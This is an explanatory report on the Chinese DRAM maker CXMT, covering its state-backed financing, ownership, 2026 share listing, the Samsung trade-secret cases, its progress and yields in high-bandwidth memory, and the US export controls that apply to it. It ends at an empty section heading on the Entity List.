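# ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and US export controls on AI chips

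## How CXMT was founded, financed and grew

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is a Chinese chipmaker based in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. It makes DRAM, the fast working memory of computers and phones. It is the largest DRAM producer in China and the fourth largest in the world, behind Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron Technology of the United States. Government investors in and around Hefei paid for most of its first factory and still hold large stakes. Its shares began trading in Shanghai in July 2026.

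Memory matters to AI policy because a processor can work only as fast as data reaches it. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, therefore sit beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM dies that deliver data much faster than ordinary memory. US rules stop foreign makers from shipping HBM to China, and in July Fortune (2026) quoted an observer who called CXMT the country's best shot at making its own. Officials in Washington have debated since at least 2024 whether to add CXMT to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send covered goods, software or technology to organisations on that list.

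### DRAM, wafers, nodes and yield

A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and a transistor next to the capacitor lets the charge in and out. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting it, and the data is lost when the power goes off. Makers build to shared standards, called DDR for computers and servers and LPDDR for phones, with a number for the generation (DDR4, DDR5). Because one maker's DDR5 can largely replace another's, much of the competition is over cost per bit.

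Factories, or fabs, make the chips on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. Each wafer goes through hundreds of printing, etching and coating steps before being cut into individual dies. The amount of saleable memory from each wafer depends on the process node and the yield. A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, usually labelled in nanometres, and a newer node fits more memory on each wafer. Yield is the share of chips that work. A fab with an older node and a poor yield can process as many wafers as a rival and still sell far less memory.

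### From Qimonda's patents to fourth place

Zhu Yiming, CXMT's founder and chairman, studied physics at Tsinghua University and electrical engineering in New York State, worked in Silicon Valley, and returned to China in 2005 to found GigaDevice, which designs chips and outsources their manufacturing. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), reports that little of that experience carried over to DRAM. GigaDevice had no DRAM cell or process, and no protection against the patents that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had built up over four decades. Zhu and the Hefei city government started the venture anyway in 2016, under the name "506".

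CXMT's first licensed technology came from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in January 2009. Polaris Innovations, a subsidiary of a Canadian patent-licensing firm, bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications in 2015 for about 30 million euros, and licensed a large set of them to CXMT in December 2019. CXMT's leaders have also said the company obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

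The most useful part of this inheritance was a cell design with a "buried wordline". The wordline is the wire that switches a row of transistors on and off. Qimonda's engineers sank it into a trench in the silicon, which cut the cell's area by a quarter and reduced leakage. All three market leaders now use the same arrangement. Wang and colleagues give at least as much weight to the people CXMT hired. They included Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Siemens, Infineon and Qimonda and knew which designs could move from the laboratory to volume production. CXMT also recruited from American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms.

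In December 2019, CXMT said its first fab was producing about 20,000 wafers a month at 19 nm, a small quantity by industry standards. By 2020 it was producing 40,000. DDR5 followed around the start of 2025, on a 16 nm node that CXMT calls G4. In a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, its parent company, 长鑫科技 (2025), reported that DDR5 and LPDDR5 products rose from under 1% of its DRAM revenue in 2023 to 40% in the first half of 2025. Servers rose from 2% of that revenue in 2022 to 24% in the first half of 2025.

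CXMT's measured size depends on the unit of measurement. The table uses estimates by Wang and colleagues and by two market-research firms, Counterpoint and Omdia. The Counterpoint figures come from Fortune and from 박 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, and the Omdia figure comes from 王 (2026), in *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储*.

| What the figure counts | CXMT | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
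| Wafers a month | about 265,000 | end of 2025 | Wang and colleagues |
| Wafers a month (forecast) | about 350,000 | end of 2026 | Wang and colleagues |
| Share of world wafer capacity | 11% to 13% | 2025 | Wang and colleagues |
| Share of bits shipped | 9% | 2025 | Wang and colleagues |
| Share of shipments | about 8% | 2025 | Counterpoint, in Fortune |
| Share of sales revenue | 7.67% | fourth quarter of 2025 | Omdia, in 王 |
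| Share of sales revenue | 9% | third quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint, in 박 |

Another figure cited for CXMT, 720,000 wafers in late 2025, is a quarterly total, or 240,000 a month. It is easily confused with Samsung's capacity, which Wang and colleagues put at about 720,000 wafers a month.

CXMT is close to third place by wafer count, since the same forecast puts Micron at about 385,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. But it is far behind by revenue, with 9% of the market in the third quarter to Micron's 21%. This is partly because CXMT has older nodes and lower yields, and sells almost no HBM or other expensive products. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Rolf Bulk, an analyst at Futurum, put the company two to three generations behind its rivals in chip performance and its cost per bit 20% to 30% above theirs. Wang and colleagues estimate a gap of more than 30% for DDR5.

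### Who put in the money and who carried the losses

Private investors turned Zhu down in 2016 because they thought the starting costs were too high and the foreign makers' lead too long, according to Cao in *How China’s ‘Hefei model’ spawned a chipmaker’s multibillion-dollar IPO plan*. Hefei's government provided 80% of the first-phase funding, or 14.4bn of 18bn yuan, according to Wang and colleagues. The city used the same method with the display maker BOE and the carmaker NIO, taking a large stake in one anchor company and then bringing its suppliers nearby. One of the packaging and testing firms next to CXMT's fab earns over 99% of its revenue from CXMT.

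CXMT's legal form changed several times, according to the account ChangXin Technology (长鑫科技) gave the exchange. At first the founders' team owned the company, while a city-owned firm, Changxin Integrated, constructed the buildings and provided loans or guarantees. In November 2018 Changxin Integrated became the sole owner and contributed the buildings to the company. For the next two years CXMT was an ordinary state enterprise. It reported on its cash to its state owners every week and needed the city's asset regulator to approve large financing deals.

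In October 2020 Changxin Integrated sold 35.26% to an investment company of Hefei's economic development zone for 7bn yuan. A month later the two state owners moved 69.01% of CXMT into Qinghui Jidian, a new partnership with Zhu. The company says they did this because outside investors wanted the founders and early state shareholders tied to the business. Those investors joined in December 2020, including the second phase of China's national chip fund, an affiliate of the phone maker Xiaomi, and several banks and insurers. Another large round closed in February 2022.

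This equity paid for years of losses. A DRAM maker has to build its fabs before it can sell anything, and then depreciate them every year whatever the price of memory. CXMT's depreciation was 24.7bn yuan in 2025, according to its listing announcement, 长鑫科技's *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026). Depreciation became a heavy burden when DRAM prices roughly halved between early 2022 and the first half of 2023, and CXMT lost 16.3bn yuan in 2023 and 7.1bn in 2024. It made its first annual profit, 1.9bn yuan, in 2025, but still ended that year with an accumulated deficit of 36.65bn.

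Shareholders' capital covered that deficit. Private funds normally have to return money to their backers on a schedule. Hefei had no such deadline, which Wang and colleagues consider its decisive contribution. New investors diluted the city's stake, but Hefei never withdrew.

Investors in CXMT's fabs also bear part of the risk. CXMT owns only 30.68% of one major manufacturing subsidiary, Changxin Xinqiao, and 31.72% of another, Changxin Jidian in Beijing. It controls them because other shareholders, including Hefei's industrial investment group and companies from a Beijing development zone, have agreed to vote with it. CXMT can therefore run fabs that other investors have largely paid for, and those investors take most of the gains and losses. Of the group's 7.14bn yuan profit in 2025, only 1.87bn belonged to CXMT's own shareholders.

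### Ownership and control

Before the listing five shareholders held more than 5% each:

- Qinghui Jidian, the partnership with Zhu: 21.67%
- Changxin Integrated, which belongs to the city of Hefei: 11.71%
- the national chip fund's second phase: 8.73%
- Hefei Jixin, the employees' shareholding vehicle: 8.37%
- Anhui province's investment company: 7.91%

Qinghui Jidian, Changxin Integrated and three smaller Hefei-linked funds together held 36.8% of CXMT, which press reports usually give as the Hefei government's share. The new shares issued in July reduced that share to about 33%. State-linked investors at the city, provincial and national levels together held slightly more than half of the company before the listing.

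CXMT nevertheless says that it has no controlling shareholder. It argues that the city controls only 13.27% of the votes, because no single partner controls Qinghui Jidian, and that no shareholder can choose a majority of the eleven directors. As evidence of its independence, it cites a May 2023 board vote on additional borrowing by a subsidiary, which Zhu's nominee supported and the city's nominee opposed. Hefei's asset regulator has promised in writing never to seek control.

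The partnership's rules weaken this argument. Zhu's firm decides how Qinghui Jidian votes on ordinary matters, but all partners must agree on large ones, such as mergers or new capital. If they cannot, the decision goes to the partner with the biggest share, the development zone's investment company, which holds 51.09%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the structure is meant to manage how export-control officials and foreign investors see the company. They offer no direct evidence of that motive, and the partnership dates from 2020, well before the debate over CXMT in Washington became public. The state's influence over major decisions is much easier to establish, since it follows from the voting rules.

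### The share listing and the profits of 2026

CXMT listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, on 27 July 2026, seven weeks after the Pentagon put its main subsidiary on a list of Chinese military companies. It had planned to raise 29.5bn yuan: 7.5bn for upgrading production lines, 13bn for improving its DRAM technology and 9bn for longer-term research. Wang and colleagues found no separate HBM project among these plans. At the issue price of 8.66 yuan a share, the offering was due to raise about 57.9bn yuan before costs, nearly twice the planned sum, according to the offering notice in 中国证券报 (2026). The shares closed their first day at 49 yuan, 466% above the issue price. Three days later the company was worth 3.54 trillion yuan, more than any other on China's domestic exchanges, according to China Daily's *CXMT's rise seen as success of 'Hefei Model'*.

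CXMT's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 269.0bn yuan, more than eight times that of a year earlier, and profit for shareholders was 132.0bn yuan, according to 每日经济新闻's *长鑫科技：2026年前三季度净利润1320.4亿元 同比扭亏为盈* (2026). The company attributed these results to the worldwide DRAM shortage, much higher prices and sales volumes, and lower unit costs.

Rising prices account for most of CXMT's recent growth. Spending on AI data centres has pushed demand for memory far beyond supply. In Wang and colleagues' model, CXMT's average selling price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters up to March 2026, more than quadrupling overall. The number of bits it shipped grew by 11% in the last of those quarters.

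Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.7 times that of a year before, according to Counterpoint figures that 박 reported, while CXMT's was 7.1 times as high. CXMT's revenue would have grown 4.7-fold if it had only kept its share of the market, so its gain in share accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.5. That factor is a rough measure of how much CXMT's own output and products contributed to its growth. It may overstate their contribution somewhat, because CXMT sells almost nothing but ordinary DRAM, whose price may have risen faster than the market average.

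CXMT's business also improved. Chief executive Cao Kanyu told investors in November that the three fabs were using more of their capacity and that better yields had cut manufacturing costs (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Tencent and ByteDance have begun ordering CXMT's DDR5 server memory after testing it, according to a supply-chain source cited in Liu (2026), *Can China’s memory chip giant CXMT keep thriving*. Newer products also let CXMT charge prices within 5% to 10% of the market leaders'.

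CXMT earned a gross margin above 70% in the first quarter, although Wang and colleagues estimate that its cost per bit of DDR5 was still over 30% higher than its rivals'. Only very high prices make such a margin possible at that cost. In December 2025 the company was still forecasting a loss for the year, but it ended the year with a profit. In its listing announcement, it warned that steep price rises cannot last and that a new downturn could bring losses back. Its market share has already fallen, from 10% in the second quarter of 2026 to 9% in the third.

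### The South Korean trade-secret cases

South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. The main case concerns Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process, which is the sequence of manufacturing steps and the settings for each. Patents rarely reveal a process in full, and a newcomer without it may need years of trial and error.

A trial court convicted a former Samsung department head of passing this process to CXMT and imposed a heavy sentence. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) reported that, on appeal in September 2026, the defendant admitted wrongdoing for the first time and told the judges that the process CXMT had used was Samsung's.

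Testimony in a Seoul court the month before was consistent with this. According to *L'entreprise chinoise CXMT s'appuie sur une technologie Samsung*, a former engineer surnamed Jeon, who had worked at Samsung for 28 years, said that CXMT had planned to build its DRAM business on Samsung's manufacturing know-how instead of developing its own from scratch. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* attributes the account to the Korean newspaper Maeil Business. CNews' *Дерзкий китайский новичок, покоривший мировой рынок DRAM, использовал украденные у Samsung технологии* (2026) reports that the engineer was sentenced to seven years.

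The authorities arrested ten former Samsung employees on suspicion of taking secrets that Samsung had spent five years and more than US$1 billion developing. One of the ten allegedly went on to head development at CXMT.

The conviction is of an individual, and it was still under appeal in September. It supports the finding that Samsung's process went to CXMT, but the public evidence on how far CXMT built its production on that process is mainly testimony. A defendant on appeal has reason to show remorse, but the admission that CXMT used the process carries some weight because it makes the harm to Samsung look greater.

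In its July listing announcement, CXMT wrote that it had done independent research for many years and that its core technology came out of that work. The statement does not address the 18 nm process.

The Qimonda and Samsung accounts can both be true. Qimonda's patents cover the design of the memory cell, while the Korean cases concern the manufacturing process at 18 nm, close to the 19 nm at which CXMT began production. The Polaris licence also dates from December 2019, when CXMT's first fab was already running, so it cannot by itself explain how the company learned to make DRAM in volume. Hired engineers, CXMT's own research and leaked Samsung know-how could each have helped, but the testimony so far does not show how much each contributed.

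## What high-bandwidth memory is and how far CXMT has got

### Why memory limits AI accelerators

A chatbot writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the AI accelerator has to read the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from memory. It performs only about two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition, before it needs the next one. The chatbot's writing speed therefore depends mostly on how fast the memory can deliver the weights.

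Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for example, can perform about a thousand trillion operations a second at peak and read 4 terabytes a second from memory, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That is about 250 operations for every byte read. If each weight takes up one byte, answering a single user requires only two operations per byte, so more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip can read the weights once and use them for everyone. But each conversation also has its own working data, which the chip must read again for every token.

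HBM raises bandwidth mainly by using more wires. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines, each carrying up to 9.6 gigabits a second, according to the industry specifications in Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. There are eight bits in a byte, so:

1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,229 gigabytes a second, or about 1.2 terabytes

HBM3, the generation before, has the same number of lines at 6.4 gigabits a second, which gives about 0.8 terabytes.

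A chip with four HBM3E stacks can read about 4.9 terabytes a second from memory. That is enough to read a 70-gigabyte model 70 times a second, so one user can get at most 70 tokens a second. With four HBM3 stacks, the limit is 47. For Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which has the same processor as the 950DT but slower memory (1.6 terabytes a second), the limit is 23.

Capacity matters as well as speed, because a model that does not fit on one chip has to be split across several. An HBM3E stack holds 24 gigabytes with eight DRAM dies or 36 with twelve. According to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026), HBM now makes up half the production cost of an AI chip.

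### How makers build a stack and where they lose chips

An HBM stack starts as ordinary-looking DRAM wafers and ends up in the same package as a processor:

1. A DRAM fab makes the memory dies. They are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and have to meet stricter requirements, so fewer fit on a wafer and more of them fail.
2. Machines etch narrow, deep holes into the silicon, line them and fill them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, will carry signals and power between the layers.
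3. The maker glues each wafer to a carrier for support, grinds it down to about 0.05 mm and cuts it into dies.
4. A bonding machine stacks eight or twelve dies, usually joining them with tiny solder bumps. A newer method, hybrid bonding, joins copper pads directly and allows many more connections in the same area.
5. At the bottom of the stack goes a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the memory and the processor.
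6. The maker tests the finished stack.
7. A packaging firm mounts the stack and the processor side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with wiring fine enough for thousands of data lines, and tests the whole package.

A fab can test its dies before stacking and throw out the bad ones fairly cheaply, but later failures cost more. One cracked die or bad joint can ruin a stack of otherwise good dies, and a stack that fails after mounting can waste a working processor too. Heat and warping cause many of these failures, which are harder to avoid with thinner dies and taller stacks.

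The losses multiply because every layer has to work. If each layer independently succeeds 98% of the time, all twelve layers succeed about 78% of the time (0.98¹²). At 90% per layer, that falls to 28%. Eight layers at 90% would give 43%, which is one reason a newcomer starts with shorter stacks.

In June 2026 Wang and colleagues modelled the yield of CXMT's eight-layer HBM3. They assumed that 35% of the DRAM dies work and 70% of the stacks built from good dies work, for an overall yield of about 25%. The 70% figure implies a success rate of roughly 95.6% for each layer. At that rate, 59% of twelve-layer stacks built from good dies would work, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%.

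They call stacking the major obstacle to CXMT's HBM, but in their model CXMT loses more at the DRAM stage. They also expect packaging problems to be easier to fix, because CXMT and partners such as Tongfu Microelectronics face fewer export restrictions on packaging than CXMT does in its fabs.

### From HBM2 to HBM3E

CXMT's first HBM product was HBM2, the second generation, which South Korean firms introduced in 2016. Grunewald and Akula wrote in February 2026 that CXMT was still manufacturing HBM2 and was reportedly skipping a generation to catch up.

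CXMT's next target was HBM3. It had delivered samples made on its 16 nm node to Huawei by October 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*, and large-scale production was due in 2026. That schedule slipped, which TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed to technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese suppliers. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, relaying a ZDNet Korea report, described HBM3 as still in testing, with materials ordered only for a sample run. In June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was increasingly likely to drop HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E because its customers would want something more competitive by 2027.

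On 31 August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware called this stage risk production, which means running wafers before the process is fully proven. Reuters' summary, *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026), said that Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the Beijing chip designer Cambricon were already testing the memory with their processors and could use it in products in 2027 if all went well. CXMT planned to expand output that year.

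Reuters followed on 28 October with its own report, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), in which two unnamed people said that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers. They did not name the recipients or say when the samples were sent, but T-Head and Cambricon must have had some by August if they were testing them then.

One of the two expected limited production to begin within the next two months, which seems to contradict the August report that production had begun. Most likely the August output was a trial run and the October plan was for the first memory to go into products. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that near the end of November no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

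CXMT's HBM3E may also perform worse than its name implies. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests it performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3 than to SK Hynix's HBM3E. In the example of the 70-gigabyte model, that would mean a speed nearer 47 tokens a second than 70. Samsung, meanwhile, was already expanding sales of HBM4, the next generation.

Nikkei's sources, cited in Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*, say CXMT plans dedicated HBM lines at its new Shanghai site, mainly for Chinese accelerators. CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working* gives the end of 2026 as the target for HBM production there. That looks early, since Wang and colleagues expect the site's first phase to start increasing its output only in 2027. Tom's Hardware warned in January that assembling the stacks could limit CXMT's HBM production even if its DRAM dies are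 good. Chinese toolmakers including Naura and U-Precision are working on assembly machines.

### What a yield of 20% to 30% costs

Reuters' two sources put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, against around 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT did not comment, and SK Hynix did not immediately respond. The range is consistent with the 25% that Wang and colleagues modelled for HBM3 four months earlier, though neither is a published measurement. They also expected HBM3E to have a lower yield than HBM3, so CXMT may have improved somewhat since June.

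If both companies' figures cover the whole process from wafer to finished stack, CXMT needs 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix for each good stack. The table assumes, for illustration, 500 dies on a wafer and eight dies in a stack.

| Overall yield | Good stacks per wafer | Wafers for one million good stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (SK Hynix) | about 44 | 23,000 |
| 30% (CXMT, high) | about 19 | 53,000 |
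| 20% (CXMT, low) | about 12 | 80,000 |

Assuming a different number of dies per wafer would change the last two columns but not the ratio between the companies. The meaning of "yield" matters more. Reuters defines it as the share of chips coming off the line that meet specifications, which could refer only to finished stacks. If so, losses from bad DRAM dies would be additional. With the 35% die yield that Wang and colleagues assume, a 25% stack yield would give an overall yield of just 9%.

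Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM gives CXMT more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and, during the 2026 shortage, also earns a higher margin. They put CXMT's HBM capacity at only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. They expect it to reach 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, partly because they assume that the government will push for it.

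Reuters' sources said CXMT is going ahead at these yields because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough advanced memory. One source expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign products. Buyers may accept that, since HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

### How many accelerators China's HBM could equip

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argued that Huawei would soon have enough processor dies and that HBM would limit its output instead. The Decoder reported the accompanying forecast for CXMT. Grunewald and Akula later made an estimate for all Chinese makers, and Epoch AI modelled the supply available to Huawei. All three cover 2026.

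| Source | Date of estimate | HBM counted | Accelerators | Stacks in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, in The Decoder | September 2025 | CXMT: 2 million stacks | 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs | 8 |
| Grunewald and Akula | February 2026 | all Chinese makers: 7 million stacks | about 600,000, similar to Nvidia's H100 | 8 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's: about 1 million stacks | about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs | 4 |

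Grunewald and Akula write of 7 million "dies", but their result is correct only if they mean stacks. They assume that each accelerator uses eight stacks and that 70% of packaged accelerators work, so 7 million stacks would yield about 610,000 working accelerators (7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8). They call the estimate highly uncertain.

Epoch AI counts about half as many HBM stacks as SemiAnalysis but estimates a similar number of accelerators, because its estimate is for the 950DT, which uses four stacks, and SemiAnalysis's is for the 910C, which uses eight. Epoch AI assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese maker, produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. On those assumptions, CXMT's output would equip about 280,000 950DTs if Huawei got all of it.

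Epoch AI's estimate is the most useful of the three because it uses newer wafer figures and accounts for production time. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, rather than averaging that rate over the year, and that it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing an accelerator. These two assumptions reduce its 2026 estimate by three quarters.

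Even so, 240,000 may be too high. The 950DT needs memory of at least HBM3 class, and CXMT was only preparing for limited HBM3E production in late October. On Epoch AI's own timing, wafers that CXMT started after July would become accelerators only in 2027. The estimate could still be right if CXMT or XMC has been supplying Huawei quietly. Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name and, as Downing notes, has not named the source.

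CXMT's output should grow quickly if it adds wafers as planned. But Epoch AI still expects the accelerators Huawei makes with only Chinese HBM in 2028 to provide about 1% as much total computing power as those Nvidia makes. By then, Huawei's weaker processors would account for nearly as much of the gap as the memory shortage.

### Stockpiles, smuggling and other kinds of memory

Most of Huawei's accelerators in 2026 do not depend on Chinese HBM at all. Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.5 million units breaks down as follows:

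- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with memory that is not HBM
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with foreign HBM from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with HBM from CXMT and XMC
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026

Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the US ban of December 2024 took effect, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by The Decoder. At eight stacks each, that was enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI now expects it to run out during 2026. Much of it is older HBM2E in 16-gigabyte stacks, which do not fit the 950DT.

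Smuggling has continued. Wang and colleagues describe companies re-exporting HBM through offices in third countries, or shipping it inside partly assembled modules and removing it in China. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Huawei was telling some clients in November 2026 to find their own HBM. The volumes are much less certain. Epoch AI inferred its figures from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls them highly speculative.

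CXMT may also have supplied the memory for the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs. Epoch AI thinks these chips use something close to LPDDR phone memory, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. CXMT makes LPDDR in large quantities. If it was the supplier, its ordinary memory went into at least three times as many Huawei accelerators in 2026 as its HBM did. The 950PR is best at processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory, and is slower at generating the answer.

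Huawei is also designing HBM that departs from the industry standard. At a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027, it will present a design with twice the data-pin density of the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). The conference paper's title, quoted in Faisal's *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins of Samsung* (2026), mentions 4,096 data lines and five bonded layers. That is four times as many lines as HBM3E has, so each line would need to run at only 2.4 gigabits a second to match the bandwidth of an HBM3E stack, and slower DRAM could be good enough.

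The design bonds whole wafers together, so the maker cannot pick out the good dies first, and a bad die on one wafer spoils the good ones above and below it. If 80% of the dies on each wafer work, only about a third of five-layer stacks contain no bad die. A conference paper does not show how many stacks Huawei can obtain. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026) reported that CXMT will present its own memory research at the same event.

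Other Chinese firms are at an earlier stage. JHICC makes HBM2E on a small scale, mainly for testing and niche uses, according to TrendForce. The flash-memory maker YMTC is moving into HBM assembly. ChinaTechNews.com's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) collects reports that Huawei is building DRAM fabs with the Shenzhen memory maker SwaySure to secure its own HBM. Huawei denies these reports.

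CXMT has another option in customised and 3D DRAM, according to *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026), which draws on a ZDNet Korea report. One version bonds memory above or below the processor instead of beside it. HBM has to connect along the processor's edges, but memory bonded this way can connect across the whole face of the chip, so bandwidth can grow with the chip's area. Samsung and SK Hynix are moving cautiously because they earn so much from standard products, which gives CXMT an opening. Chinese firms have made several sample chips and are working on projects with customers. It is not yet clear whether the approach can match HBM for running AI models, what it will cost or what yields it will reach in volume production.

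## What US rules already restrict

CXMT is not on the Entity List, but US export controls already restrict much of what it needs to make advanced memory. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces these controls, restricts shipments of some products to any buyer in China. It also restricts American goods and help for any Chinese factory that makes chips above certain technical limits. Since January 2025, those limits have covered CXMT's main production nodes.

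### How the definition of advanced DRAM changed

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for goods going to Chinese fabs that made advanced chips, and for Americans who wanted to support production there. For DRAM, "advanced" meant a half pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines in a repeating pattern) of 18 nm or less.

CXMT had described one of its nodes as 17 nm. It later said the node was closer to 18.5 nm, which put it just outside the US export limit and let the company keep buying advanced American tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT 18.5nm node allegedly complies with U.S. export rules*.

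The half pitch was also a weak measure because a maker could fit more memory into the same area by redesigning the cell or stacking dies, without shrinking the half pitch. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore dropped the measure in its December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The rule instead classed DRAM as advanced if its memory cell was smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

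BIS meant these figures to match the old 18 nm limit, but it had taken them from an industry roadmap's theoretical model. Real 18 nm chips have larger cells and hold less memory per square millimetre. About six weeks later BIS corrected the figures in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). DRAM now counts as advanced if it meets any one of these conditions:

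- a cell area below 0.0026 µm²
- more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre
- more than 3,000 through-silicon vias in each die, which covers dies meant for HBM even if they come from an older node

Choe (2025), of the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, measured chips from three CXMT nodes. The table compares those measurements with each definition.

| CXMT node | Feature size | Cell area (µm²) | Gigabits per mm² | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
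|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 23.8 nm | 0.0044 | 0.101 | not caught | not caught | not caught |
| G3 | 18.0 nm | 0.0025 | 0.179 | on the limit | not caught | caught by cell area |
| G4 | 16.0 nm | 0.0020 | 0.239 | caught | not caught | caught by both figures |

The October 2022 column is the least certain, because Choe's feature size may not be exactly the half pitch BIS meant. The December 2024 definition narrowly excluded G4, just as CXMT was starting DDR5 production on that node. It would still have covered HBM made from the same dies, because BIS divides the capacity of the whole stack by its footprint.

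BIS treats each building as a separate facility. If wafers can move between connected buildings during production, exporters must assume all of them make advanced chips unless they can show otherwise. A G1 line is therefore outside the factory controls only if it is in a separate building from any G3 or G4 production.

### Controls on HBM and the tools for making it

The December 2024 rule also requires a licence to send HBM to China, including HBM made in South Korea. It applies to any stack with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. This is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area. For an HBM3E stack with an assumed area of 110 mm²:

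1,229 ÷ 110 ≈ 11 gigabytes a second per square millimetre

HBM3 has a memory bandwidth density of about 7 GB/s per square millimeter on the same assumption. All HBM in production when BIS wrote the rule exceeded the limit. BIS limited bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth so that chip designers could not get around the rule by using more, smaller stacks.

BIS presumes that it will refuse the licence if the buyer is headquartered in China. It presumes that it will approve the licence if a company from outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo is importing HBM for its own operations in one of those countries.

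A licence exception also covers slower HBM, below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. For a 110 mm² stack, that means less than 363 gigabytes a second, under half the speed of HBM3. The exporter must be American or from an allied country, sell directly to the designer of the finished chip and ship straight to the packaging site. When a packaging site whose owners are outside the approved countries returns the chips, the exporter must count the stacks in them and investigate any discrepancy above 1%.

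These limits apply only to HBM sold separately. Advanced AI chips include HBM, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* points out. Once HBM is packaged with a processor, BIS applies its processor limits instead. Companies can therefore legally export HBM to China if it is packaged with a processor slow enough to fall below those limits.

The rule's literal wording may also cover CXMT's own HBM, because it applies to transfers within China and to foreign HBM made with American tools. BIS has few ways to enforce the rule when both the seller and the buyer are Chinese.

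The same package of rules added controls on 24 types of chipmaking tools and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Two of the tools are for making through-silicon vias. One etches holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. The other removes silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the ends of the vias. BIS also restricted a tool for 3D DRAM that coats the inside of holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide. These controls apply to every buyer in China, so they cover CXMT whether or not it is on the Entity List.

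The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued another chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in November 2026. The changes in its summary concern data centres, AI processors and the foundries that make them, and none is about memory.

### What an Entity List entry would add

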